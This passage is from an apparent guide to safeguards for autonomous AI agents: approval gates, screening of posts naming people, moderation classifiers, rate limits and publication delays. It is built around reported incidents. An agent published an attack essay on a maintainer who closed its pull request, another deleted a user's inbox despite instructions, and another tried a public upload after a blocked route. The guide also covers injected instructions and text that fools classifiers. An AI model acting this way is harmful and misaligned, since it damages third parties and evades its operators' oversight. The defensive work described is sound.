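It makes sense to remove permissions like that first, because nobody would notice their absence. Restrictions that keep interrupting the work lead operators to switch to a broader token, as happened with Cursor, and once the agent is running smoothly again, little prompts anyone to narrow it.

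## Requiring human approval before a post or message goes out

Permissions can't deal with an action that the agent's job requires but that the agent might do badly, such as opening a pull request that contains an accusation. An approval gate holds such an action until a person allows or denies it. Reviewing each held action takes the operator some time, and the evidence on how people answer approval prompts is fairly discouraging, so it matters a lot which actions the operator holds.

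### How OpenClaw's gate works

Suppose an operator wants to read every blog post before it goes out. They write a small plugin that uses OpenClaw's hook on tool calls, and a post then goes through these steps:

1. The model selects a tool and fills in its parameters. Nothing has left the machine yet.
2. OpenClaw runs the hook, which checks the tool's name and parameters. If the call is one the operator wants to review, the hook returns a request for approval, with a title, a description and a list of permitted answers.
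3. OpenClaw freezes the parameters. Other plugins can still block the call, but they can't change what the operator is about to approve.
4. The agent's run pauses while the Gateway sends the prompt to the operator, either on a local screen or through a chat service such as Slack.
5. The operator answers. "Allow once" lets the frozen call run. "Deny" blocks it and returns a refusal to the model, which can then carry on with something else.

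An agent that works at night will often request approval when nobody is there to answer. In OpenClaw's May 2026 documentation, a request that timed out normally blocked the action, but a plugin could let it through. By September, the developers had deprecated that option, with the note "Unresolved approvals always deny". Refusing an action when the check can't be completed, known as failing closed, is the right behaviour for public posts. With this rule, if Rathbun's operator had slept through part of the 59-hour run, they would have woken to some refused drafts. However, the documentation's examples use timeouts of one or two minutes, which suit someone at a keyboard. An operator who looks at their phone a few times a day needs a much longer timeout, or nearly every request will expire.

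Shell commands have a separate approval system with a different rule. According to OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO*, when nobody can answer a request to run a command, the framework uses the fallback the operator has configured for that machine. Rathbun published through the command line, so an operator with a similar agent should set this fallback to "deny".

A plugin can also offer an "allow always" option. OpenClaw's standard hook treats this as approval of the current call only, unless the plugin's author has written code to save that choice. A plugin that requires approval before publishing should leave the option out, because a harmless post about a bug doesn't show that the next post will be safe.

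### What the approver has to see

To judge a post, the operator needs its full text, its destination and the names of the people in it. The full text won't fit in OpenClaw's approval prompt, which caps the title at 80 characters and the description at 256, or about 40 words. Rathbun's attack ran to about 1,100 words. The operator therefore has to read the draft somewhere else, such as a private folder, and use the prompt only to approve or reject it. A description like this would fit: "Publish to the public blog: 'Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story', 1,100 words. Names Scott Shambaugh. Draft in review folder."

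The text that goes out must be the draft the operator read. Freezing the parameters guarantees this only if the text is one of them. When an agent publishes by running an upload command, OpenClaw freezes the command, but the agent could presumably still edit the file after the operator reads it and before it is uploaded. The operator can prevent this by giving the agent a publishing tool that takes the whole text and the destination as parameters, and by removing any credential that would let the agent publish another way.

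*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of agent security designs, finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line, and that prompts with no context leave users "essentially guessing".

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much the content of an approval prompt matters. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, so only someone who knows where the report's contents came from can see the problem.

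The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each person saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact tool parameters as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
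| The same facts, organised around the combined effect of the steps | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. The benefit of reorganising the facts is uncertain, because with only 20 people per group, the interval for that difference includes zero. The volunteers were also unpaid, and the analysis was exploratory. People with the best prompt still approved about a quarter of the harmful requests, even though half of all requests in the test were harmful.

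As with the invoice report, the command to publish Rathbun's essay would have looked like the ones before it, because the agent was uploading to a blog it already used. An approval prompt built on the same principles would also have shown that the post named the maintainer who had just closed the agent's pull request. An operator might well skim past the title but would be less likely to miss that detail.

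### A gate compared with an instruction

The OpenClaw agent that deleted much of Summer Yue's inbox had an instruction to ask first, but no approval gate to enforce it. This matters most when the operator does nothing, because an agent with only an instruction can carry on until someone stops it. A gate that fails closed would have held the first deletion until Yue approved it, so she would have lost no emails if she hadn't responded.

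Reports differ on how many emails the agent deleted. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) gives the number as more than 200, the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) gives it as hundreds, and Goldman (2026) writes in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agent deleted the entire inbox. All three seem to rely on Yue's own posts, so they amount to a single account. That account is believable, because a director of alignment gains little by announcing what she called a "rookie mistake".

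A badly designed gate might not have protected her inbox either. Reviewing 200 deletions one at a time, at 20 seconds each, would have taken more than an hour, and she would probably have started clicking "allow" without checking well before the end. A better gate would have shown her the whole list once and then let the agent delete only the emails on it. Some agent systems already ask for approval of a plan instead of each step, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security* describes as a way to reduce fatigue.

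### How people answer approval prompts

Much of the data on human approval comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which for a long time asked by default before running a command or changing a file. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that Anthropic published a study in February 2026 of how people supervise the agent, based on millions of interactions with Claude Code and the company's public API. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and The Decoder reports that this share rose above 40% by around the 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps versus 5% for new users.

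Anthropic interprets this as users changing strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. It also concedes, in text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that some of the shift may come from users changing a default they never liked. Stepping in works reasonably well for code, which a programmer can fix before anyone uses it, but people may have read a public post before the operator steps in.

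Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests are probably harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They are at least reading the plans, although they may reject one because they dislike the approach and not because they see a danger in it.

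The same article reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The 13.6% figure may be too low for an operator protecting their own reputation, because the testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts with its own product. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, since the testers had as little at stake at the start as at the end.

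In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry, who are more like a hobbyist's friends and family. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve or reject each action individually and blocked 59.6% of the seven. A second group, for whom a model handled the routine actions and passed on the rest, blocked 53.9%. A third group set rules in advance for four types of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and blocked only about 40%. This group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, but when the agent asked about one of the seven overreaching actions, they approved it two-thirds of the time.

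One of the seven was a public post announcing that the user was travelling. People in every group approved it less often than any other action. It was approved by 20.6% of those asked to approve each action, 29.5% of those with the model reviewer and 48.4% of those whose own rules had told the agent to ask. Even in a simulation with nothing at stake, people seem to have treated publishing as more serious than spending $25 on an airport lounge, and an approval gate on public posts can make use of that caution.

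The refusal rate was 13.6% for Anthropic's testers, 45% for Hossain and colleagues' volunteers with the plainest prompt, and 59.6% for Yan's first group. The studies differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but one likely reason for the gap is how often something harmful came up. Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command in a session of ordinary ones, while harmful requests made up half of the volunteers' prompts and seven of Yan's 18. A real operator's situation is closer to that of Anthropic's testers, since Rathbun, as far as anyone knows, attacked one person in the middle of a lot of routine work.

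Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, advise against treating repeated approval as a settled preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. That advice applies to any framework that tries to reduce the number of prompts by learning from past answers. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, and found that people's scrutiny depends on factors such as time pressure and trust in the agent. They also recommend that tools let users distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting the whole approach. This distinction matters for a persona with a grudge. Rejecting a blog post that accuses someone does not tell the agent to drop the subject, and it may make the same accusation in a comment. The approval requirement therefore has to cover every channel on which the agent could repeat the accusation.

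### Reviewers that are themselves models

If people approve nearly everything, a framework could have a second model review the routine requests and leave the rest to the operator. OpenClaw offers this for shell commands, and its *Permission modes* recommends it for coding agents. A command on the operator's allowlist runs immediately. Any other command goes to the reviewer, which can approve it for one run if the risk is low. If the reviewer is unsure or times out, the request goes to a person. The operator can choose a stronger model for the reviewer than for the agent.

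OpenClaw's announcement gives no error rates, but it lists what the reviewer receives: the command and its arguments, the working directory, the names of environment variables, the machine and an analysis of the command's structure. The list doesn't include the contents of files the command uploads. A reviewer with this information could catch a command that wipes a disk, but Rathbun's essay would presumably look like a routine upload to a familiar blog.

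Anthropic has published much more about the reviewer in Claude Code, which it calls auto mode. Auto mode has been the default on most individual and team plans since August 2026, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), release 2.1.283 extended it to every plan. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages. A fast filter first makes a yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same information again, reasoning step by step. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but none of the agent's other text. Anthropic removed that text so that the agent couldn't persuade the reviewer to approve an action, which should also reduce the influence of a persuasive persona.

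The reviewer can make a mistake by blocking a harmless action or by letting a harmful one through. Anthropic measured both kinds of mistake on its own data. It also hired Apollo Research, an AI safety firm, to attack the system, and used Apollo's findings to strengthen it. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises the test with the harshest result, which came from outside Anthropic and used 128 deliberately ambiguous requests about managing servers and software.

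| Test | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Real cases of the agent overstepping | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands shown to the paid testers | 1,053 | Missed 11% |
| Apollo's artificial attacks, after the changes | Not given | Missed 7% |
| Ambiguous requests, reported by Machine Heart | 128 | Missed 81% |

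The 52 real cases are the closest match for an agent like Rathbun, because the agent in them was trying to help and went too far. But the 17% miss rate comes from only nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 81% figure came from requests chosen to be hard to judge, and partly from file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without review. It is a poor estimate of everyday performance, but it shows how much these figures depend on the choice of cases.

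In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but then accepted a vague sign of consent. An operator who has typed "you respond, dont ask me" has given that kind of sign.

Another problem is that the reviewer's rules target other harms. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists blocks on destroying data, leaking secrets and publishing sensitive details that the user hadn't authorised for that audience. An essay that insults a maintainer using only public information would probably not trigger those rules, so content screening would have to catch it.

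In Yan's experiment, the model reviewer referred all seven overreaching actions to a person, along with three that the task required. The people it asked approved 46% of the overreaching actions. Even an accurate reviewer can't make up for a tired operator's mistakes if it leaves the decision to the operator. Claude Code mostly avoids this problem by blocking the action and having the agent look for another way. It turns to a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the run if no one is available.

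When one method fails, an agent may try a worse one. At Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode stopped it.

An operator can use different kinds of reviewer for different actions. Even in auto mode, Claude Code asks a person about any tool that the user has put under an "ask" rule. OpenClaw handles approvals for shell commands separately from those that a plugin requests, so a model could review the commands while the operator reads the posts. This split only works if the agent can't publish from the shell.

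### Which actions deserve a prompt

If an agent asks for approval 40 times a day and the operator spends 20 seconds on each request, approvals take 13 minutes and 20 seconds a day. Twenty seconds is realistic because Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took a median of 16 to 23 seconds with the two simpler prompts, though Yan's participants took only about eight seconds per action. That time is spread over 40 interruptions, nearly all for routine actions such as running a test, so the operator soon learns to say yes every time and gives the one request that matters the same few seconds as the others.

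If the same agent asks only about its four public posts, and the operator takes a minute to review each, the total is four minutes. That is less than a third of the time, and the operator gives each decision three times as long. A minute is enough for a comment or a short post. An essay as long as Rathbun's takes four or five minutes to read, so a day with one essay and three short posts would take about eight minutes, still less than 13. The operator can also read all the drafts in one sitting, as long as the requests don't expire first.

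An approval prompt is most useful when an action reaches someone other than the operator, is hard to undo and happens only a few times a day. Going by the inventory of Rathbun's public actions, that includes every blog post and every private message to someone the operator hasn't approved. It also includes any change to a record that might belong to another person, such as the gym reservation that Andrew's agent reportedly cancelled. Pull requests to a short list of projects usually don't need approval, since a maintainer will review them anyway. Reading files, editing code and running tests inside a sandbox shouldn't require approval, because permissions can limit what that work affects without anyone having to watch it.

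It is harder to decide whether comments should need approval. An agent that leaves two a day can ask about both, but a busy one could bring the operator back to 40 prompts. A persona that exists to chat on social media poses the same problem. Reading 40 posts a day at a minute each would take 40 minutes, and few hobbyists would keep that up for long. Such an operator can have the agent post less, or let a screening program pick out the posts a person needs to read.

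## Screening text about named people

Outbound screening checks each finished text before the agent posts it, to find the ones about another person. An operator whose agent posts 40 times a day won't read every post, but might read those few.

### From finished text to a decision

A screen works in four steps:

1. The framework passes the finished text to the screening program before delivering it.
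2. The program looks for people in the text, such as full names, account handles and links to someone's profile.
3. If it finds someone, it judges whether the text accuses that person of something, insults them or exposes their private life.
4. It sends the text, holds it or blocks it.

For chat messages, the first step is handled by OpenClaw's message_sending hook, which lets a plugin rewrite the text or cancel the message, according to OpenClaw's *Message and delivery hooks*. The hook can't hold a message, so the plugin has to cancel it and save the text somewhere private for the operator to send later. For calls to the message tool, the operator can use OpenClaw's approval gate instead.

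Cancelling a message is safer than rewriting it, although rewriting lets the message go out, perhaps with the name removed. A cancellation is final whatever the other plugins do. When several plugins rewrite a message, each one receives the original text and only the last rewrite is used. If one plugin removes a name and a later one tidies the formatting, the final message still contains the name. In an earlier version of OpenClaw, each plugin received the previous plugin's rewrite, so a setup that worked then could now fail this way. Rewriting also seems not to work for spoken replies, where it changes only the transcript that the hook receives.

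OpenAI warns that its moderation service may return an error instead of scores. A plugin that checks only whether the service flagged the text could then let everything through, so the plugin should hold the message whenever it gets an error or no answer.

Text sent through a shell, as Rathbun's essay was, never reaches the message hook. To screen blog posts, the operator needs the same kind of publishing tool that the approval gate relies on.

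### Holding every post that names an outsider

The simplest design skips the third step. The operator writes a short list of names the agent may mention freely, and the program holds any post that names someone else. It treats an accusation the same way whether the persona makes it politely or rudely.

The list of exempt names should contain only the operator, the agent itself and names that appear in technical terms, such as "Dijkstra's algorithm". It should leave out the people the agent works with, even though their names come up most often. Rathbun attacked a maintainer it had just dealt with, so an operator who had listed Matplotlib's maintainers would have let the essay through.

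Handles are easy to find because they usually start with @. Full names are harder, since software can mistake products for people or miss unusual names, and when it misses a name, the post goes out. A post can also identify someone without naming them, as in "the maintainer who closed my pull request". A comment in someone's own discussion thread may not need even a description. The operator can partly fix this by treating every reply as if it named the person it answers, but a hostile persona could still deliberately use descriptions to avoid the screening.

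How many posts the rule holds for review depends on what the agent writes about. A coding agent that rarely mentions anyone would have few posts held, but one that thanks every reviewer by name would leave the operator many harmless thank-you notes to read. For a persona that comments on politicians or celebrities, the operator would be back to approving nearly every post.

### General moderation classifiers

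A moderation classifier is a model that sorts text into categories of harm. A hobbyist can get one for free. Meta's Llama Guard 4 runs on the operator's own hardware and needs a single graphics processor. OpenAI's free moderation service runs on OpenAI's servers.

Llama Guard uses a list of hazards from MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* defines defamation as text that is "both verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation". *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) gives the fuller MLCommons definition, which permits damaging information about a living person if it appears to be true. The definition also permits falsehoods about fictional characters and people who have been dead for at least 25 years.

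OpenAI's service has no defamation category. Its "harassment" category covers content that "expresses, incites, or promotes harassing language towards any target", and "harassment/threatening" covers harassment that also includes violence or serious harm. The two classifiers therefore have different gaps.

| What the text does to the person | Llama Guard 4 | OpenAI's moderation service |
|---|---|---|
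| Accuses them falsely | Defamation, if the claim is verifiably false | No category |
| Insults them | Hate, but only for attacks based on characteristics such as race or disability | Harassment |
| Threatens them | Non-violent crimes, which include threats and intimidation | Harassment/threatening, if the threat involves violence or serious harm |
| Exposes them | Privacy, if the information is sensitive, non-public and a danger to their security | No category |

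The MLCommons definition of hate expressly allows text that demeans people for their profession or politics, and its privacy definition allows publicly available information. An essay could therefore use public sources to attack a volunteer's character without breaking these rules.

There is no good current figure for how accurately either classifier detects defamation or harassment of a named person. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (2024) reports the closest figure for defamation, an F1 score of 0.967. F1 combines recall, the share of harmful texts a classifier catches, with precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and a perfect score is 1. But the score is for an older model built for conversations about images, and Meta tested it on its own examples. The score is surprisingly high for a judgment that depends on facts outside the text, so the false statements in the test may have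 been easy to recognise.

Meta reports Llama Guard 4's results only as an average across 13 categories. In English, the model caught 69% of harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones. Meta warns that judging defamation may require factual, up-to-date knowledge, and recommends a more complex system for anyone for whom defamation is a major concern.

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports scores of 0.832 for harassment and 0.637 for threatening harassment. These scores summarise the trade-off between precision and recall across all thresholds, with a maximum of 1. They don't give the miss rate at the threshold an operator would use. OpenAI published the document in June 2026, but the tests date from the model's release in September 2024.

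Independent results are worse. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 classifiers on artificial examples based on real platforms' rules. On three groups of social media platforms, Llama Guard 4 caught 55% to 60% of the texts that broke the rules, and OpenAI's newer moderation model caught 14% to 18%. The comparison is rather unfair to OpenAI, because the platforms' rules cover things its service has no category for, such as misinformation.

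WildGuard, from the research institute AllenAI, had the highest recall, at 85% to 88%. Its scores imply that it also flagged very roughly 40% to 50% of the harmless texts, assuming equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones. The researchers had made the harmless texts deliberately difficult by rewriting harmful ones on the same topic. Ordinary posts about bug fixes should cause far fewer false alarms.

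Kang and colleagues also added text designed to fool the classifiers. WildGuard then missed 10% to 24% of the social media examples it had previously caught, and one version of IBM's Granite Guardian missed about 99%. A persona probably wouldn't write such text by accident, but the result is a reason not to rely on a classifier against a hostile persona. Most of the classifiers did better when they judged a whole conversation. The researchers measured this on examples about code and cybersecurity, but it probably makes sense to give a screen the discussion along with the agent's reply.

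In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, posted praise of Hitler and graphic descriptions of sexual violence against a named user. xAI began removing the posts and announced that it had taken steps to stop hate speech before Grok posted it, which is a form of outbound screening. A few days later, the company blamed an update to the code around the model, which had been live for about 16 hours and had made Grok echo users' extremist posts. xAI removed that code.

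The company had therefore changed both what shaped Grok's replies and which replies could be sent out. Its announcement described the new screening as targeting hate speech but gave no error rates. A filter that used the MLCommons definition of hate could still let through abuse of one person if the abuse was unrelated to a protected characteristic.

### A model with a written policy

The operator can also write the rules. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard model judges whether a piece of text breaks a written policy that the operator supplies. It comes in two sizes, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, and an operator with a powerful enough machine can run it locally through free programs such as Ollama.

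In OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, a policy has four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria and examples. OpenAI suggests 400 to 600 tokens, which is roughly 300 to 450 words, with four to six short examples close to the dividing line. It advises against words like "generally" and "usually", and recommends sending ambiguous cases to a person. The model can return a bare 0 or 1, or add the rule it applied and a short reason. A policy for an agent like Rathbun might begin like this:

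| Part | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Return 1 to hold the post or 0 to send it, then name the rule you applied. If you are unsure, return 1. |
| Definitions | A "person" is any living individual whom readers could identify from a name, handle, link or description. |
| Criteria | Hold text that gives a person a bad motive, character flaw or misconduct, reveals their private life, or urges readers to act against them. Send text that only discusses code or disagrees with a decision. |
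| Examples | 0: "Alex closed the request because the speed gain was small." 1: "Alex closed the request because he is afraid of being replaced." |

This policy covers people the post describes without naming, whom a rule that looks only for names would miss. The model only has to recognise that the text makes an accusation, which is usually clear from the wording. It doesn't have to judge whether the accusation is true.

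OpenAI hasn't published accuracy figures for a policy like this. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives 46.3% for the larger model and 43.6% for the smaller one on an internal test that used several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model got every one of them right. On OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset, both sizes had an F1 score of 82.9%. They scored about 79% to 80% on ToxicChat, a set of real questions that people had put to a chatbot. An operator with a single policy might expect something closer to these scores, though neither dataset is about accusations against named people. OpenAI also notes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, but few hobbyists have that many.

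The model often gets facts about people wrong. Without web access, the larger version answered 29.7% of questions correctly and 51.1% incorrectly on a test of publicly available facts about people. The smaller version, which a hobbyist is more likely to run, answered 14.2% correctly and 55.8% incorrectly. An operator who added "hold the post if the claim is false" to the policy would be relying on the model's guesses.

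A hostile agent could also include instructions to the screening model in its post. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could trick the models into printing a phrase that their main instructions told them to withhold. The tricks failed 73% of the time on the larger model and 51% on the smaller one. OpenAI ran these tests in chat, which it doesn't intend the models for, so the rates might differ when they classify posts. Still, a post also reaches the model in a user's message.

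The policy model therefore works better alongside a name rule than in place of one. If the name rule holds only a few posts a day, the operator can read all of them and use the model to look for accusations in the posts the rule lets through. If it holds too many to read, the model can put the likely accusations at the top of the list. The model shouldn't release any held posts unless the operator accepts that some attacks will get through.

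### Why a screen should hold posts and not block them

Harmful posts are rare, so most of the posts flagged by even a fairly good screen will be harmless. Suppose an agent writes 200 posts in a month and 2 of them are harmful. A screen with 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate catches 1.8 of the harmful posts on average. It also flags 5% of the 198 harmless ones, or 9.9 posts. That makes 11.7 flagged posts, of which about 15% are harmful.

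Real screens may do worse:

| Screen | Harmful posts caught, out of 2 | Harmless posts flagged, out of 198 | Share of flagged posts that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% recall, 5% false alarms | 1.8 | 9.9 | 15% |
| Llama Guard 4's English average: 69% recall, 11% false alarms | 1.4 | 21.8 | 6% |
| A name rule, if both harmful posts and 28 harmless ones name an outsider | 2 | 28 | 7% |

The second row is calculated as if the agent's posts were as hard to judge as Meta's test examples, which is probably too pessimistic for a coding blog. The 28 in the last row is a guess at how often such an agent would mention people.

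If the screen in the first row blocked everything it flagged, the agent would lose about ten good posts a month to prevent fewer than two bad ones, and most operators would switch the screen off. Holding the same posts for review would take the operator about 12 minutes a month, at a minute each, compared with more than three hours to read all 200. OpenAI similarly recommends that developers treat its moderation service's scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocking decisions, and mentions human review queues as one use for them.

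Holding flagged posts should also help the operator stay alert, though nobody has tested this for posts. In the approval experiments, people were much worse at refusing a dangerous request when nearly all the others were harmless, and the screen raises the share of harmful posts the operator sees from 1% to 15%. The remaining 0.2 harmful posts a month, or about one every five months, go out without review.

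Automatic blocking still makes sense for a few things that an agent has almost no good reason to publish, such as home addresses and bank details.

In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT would stop with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer" or one of a handful of other names. Several of the names belonged to people who had complained about ChatGPT's output, including an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after it falsely described him as a convicted criminal, and an American law professor whom it had falsely accused of sexual harassment. OpenAI told reporters that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it removed the block on that name.

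The block did stop ChatGPT from repeating the falsehoods about the mayor and the professor. But it also stopped ordinary answers about them and about anyone who shared their names, and users got no explanation. A hold would have been impractical for a service with that many users, since no staff could read every answer about a person. A hobbyist with a dozen held posts a month can read them all.

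### How each design would treat the attack on Shambaugh

A name rule would have held the essay because its title contains Shambaugh's full name. The passages Shambaugh quotes in his first post also include his GitHub handle. The lessons he quotes from the agent's second post, such as "Fight back", name no one, so the rule would have let through a post made up only of such lines.

It is much less clear what a general classifier would have done. The essay accuses Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity, and OpenAI's harassment category might cover that. But it contains no threats, and the language is milder than a lot of what people post about each other every day. Going by the definitions, Llama Guard would have had even less reason to flag it. The personal information came from public sources, and the essay doesn't demean Shambaugh for a protected characteristic. That leaves defamation, and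 most of the central claims are not verifiably false:

- The agent claimed that he had closed the request because an AI agent sent it, which was roughly true.
- It claimed that he had hidden comments from other bots. A person could check this on GitHub, but the classifier receives only the text.
- It claimed that he felt threatened and had "lashed out". No public record could settle what he felt.

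The essay also presented invented details as fact, and some of those might meet the definition. To find them, a reviewer would need to compare the essay with the record of his work. A system that could search the web might do part of this, but it couldn't establish his motives.

Under the sample policy above, gpt-oss-safeguard would probably have held the essay, because the agent attributes bad motives to Shambaugh in several lines. This is a prediction from the policy's wording, since nobody appears to have run the essay through any of these screens. An operator could test it in a few minutes by running the essay through gpt-oss-safeguard with that policy.

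All three designs leave the final decision to the operator. Rathbun's operator might have released the essay after a glance at the title, but releasing it would have required them to approve a post about a named person.

### Does screening suppress fair criticism?

Some damaging statements about people are true, and the public benefits from hearing them. An agent that reviews code might find that a maintainer has hidden a back door in a popular library. A name rule would hold that report, and so would the sample policy, since the report accuses someone of misconduct. The MLCommons definition allows damaging information that appears to be true, but a classifier that can't check the facts may rely on how the claim sounds. It could then be more likely to pass a well-written lie than a clumsy true report.

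This is a serious objection to blocking text, but a weaker one to holding it for the operator to review. The operator can read the report, check the code and publish the report, perhaps under their own name, which would also give the accused person somebody to answer. Holding delays genuine warnings, and for a back door a day's delay could matter. The operator can reduce the delay by having the screen send an alert for anything it holds, or by letting the agent report security problems privately to a project's security team.

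If an operator ignores held posts for a month, the posts are in effect blocked, including the harmless ones. A rule that holds posts naming people would also have held Rathbun's apology if the apology named Shambaugh, and an apology is worth less when it arrives a week late.

Operators can also write policies that leave more room for criticism. The sample policy lets the agent argue that closing a pull request was a mistake, that the project's rule on AI contributions is unfair, or that the maintainers' tests are badly designed. It holds posts that criticize the person who made the decision. This means holding some fair criticism, because people sometimes act from bad motives. But an agent that has read someone's public comments has little basis for judging their motives, so holding those posts loses little.

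The objection is stronger when a platform does the screening. A hobbyist who disagrees with their own screen can release the post or change the policy, but a platform's users usually can't do either. ChatGPT's users couldn't override the block on "David Mayer", and they couldn't tell which other names were blocked until someone typed one.

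## Rate limits, delays and ways to stop the agent

Approval and screening will both miss some bad posts. A rate limit determines how many more can follow before somebody notices.

### How much a cap allows

A common rate-limit design has two settings, a burst allowance b and a steady rate r. The framework keeps a count of permits that starts at b, falls by one with each action and rises by r per day until it is back at b. The agent can therefore take at most b actions at once after a quiet spell. If less than one permit is left, the next action has to wait.

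Over a time T, the agent can spend the b permits it started with and the rT permits it earns along the way. The most actions it can take before someone stops it is therefore:

b + rT

If n agents each have their own count, together they can take n times as many.

Suppose b is 1 and r is 2 posts a day. Rathbun kept running for six days after its attack. In that time, this cap would allow 1 + 2 × 6 = 13 posts, one immediately and then one every 12 hours. If the agent halts after one day without a check-in from its operator, it can publish only 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 posts.

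| When the posting stops | One agent | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| After six days | 13 posts | 1,300 posts |
| After one day without a check-in | 3 posts | 300 posts |

Without a cap, the total could be far higher. OpenClaw's scheduler wakes an agent every 30 minutes by default, according to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), a study of the AI-agent social network Moltbook. An agent that posted once each time it woke would post 288 times in six days.

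A cap per calendar day is simpler to program but looser. With a limit of two a day, an agent can publish two posts just before midnight and two just after. Whichever design the operator chooses, the count has to be stored where the agent can't edit it. It also has to be kept across restarts, or the agent will get a new allowance each time it restarts.

### The first post always gets through

The burst allowance has to be at least 1, or the agent could never post. So the first post always gets through, whatever its content. In the Rathbun case, one post did the harm. The cap above would have delayed the agent's second post about the affair, and possibly its apology. It would have delayed the attack only if the agent had published something else in the previous 12 hours.

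A rate limit does bound a campaign, which is what worries Shambaugh in The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*. He argues that someone who could once go after a few people can now hit thousands by running a hundred agents. The cap above would slow that person down but not stop them, since their agents could still attack 1,300 different people in six days and 2,100 in ten. Even if each agent were limited to one post a week, a hundred agents could publish a hundred posts in the first week.

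Anyone who set up a hundred agents for this purpose would also leave out the cap, so a platform would have to do the counting. It would need to know which accounts belong to the same person, which is difficult when agents can be, in the words of Shambaugh's forensic post, "endlessly duplicated".

A hobbyist who runs several agents for innocent reasons can have them all publish through one program that keeps a single count, so the total stays at b + rT no matter how many agents there are.

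### Caps that depend on the recipient

Thirteen posts in six days could be an acceptable diary about 13 bugs or harassment of one volunteer, and an overall cap doesn't distinguish between the two. A cap per recipient, such as one message per person per week, prevents the second case. An overall cap is still needed, since otherwise the agent could write once to everyone it can find. A blog post has no recipient, so the program would have to count the people each post names, and it would miss the same people that a name screen misses.

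A stricter limit forbids a second unsolicited message until the person replies. Someone who never answers then receives only one message, however long the agent runs. This works well for private messages but less well in a public discussion, where a person who replies only to defend themselves also permits the agent to write again. The operator could require the reply to invite an answer, but then a program has to judge what the person meant.

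A refusal is easier to recognise. X tells developers whose bots post on its network to detect common opt-out phrases and stop contacting anyone who uses them. An operator can copy this with a few lines of code that add the person to a list of people the agent cannot message. This is the only safeguard on the operator's side that lets the target stop the messages while the operator is asleep. But it only works after the target has received a message, which is too late if that message is a blackmail threat.

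### Delays between writing and publishing

A publication delay holds finished text in a queue for a set time, then publishes it unless someone cancels it. The delay therefore helps only if someone reviews the text before the time runs out. An approval gate that fails closed, by contrast, blocks any post that nobody reviews.

If the operator checks the queue every L hours and a post can arrive at any moment, a delay of D hours gives them a D/L chance of seeing the post in time, up to a maximum of 1. For someone who checks once a day, an eight-hour delay gives a one-in-three chance, and a 24-hour delay guarantees they will see it, provided they don't skip a day.

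A delay of that length would have suited Rathbun's operator, who liked to follow the agent's work by reading its blog. With a private preview of the queue, they could have read the same posts a day before anyone else. They probably would not have cancelled the attack, since they left it up even after hearing about the angry reaction.

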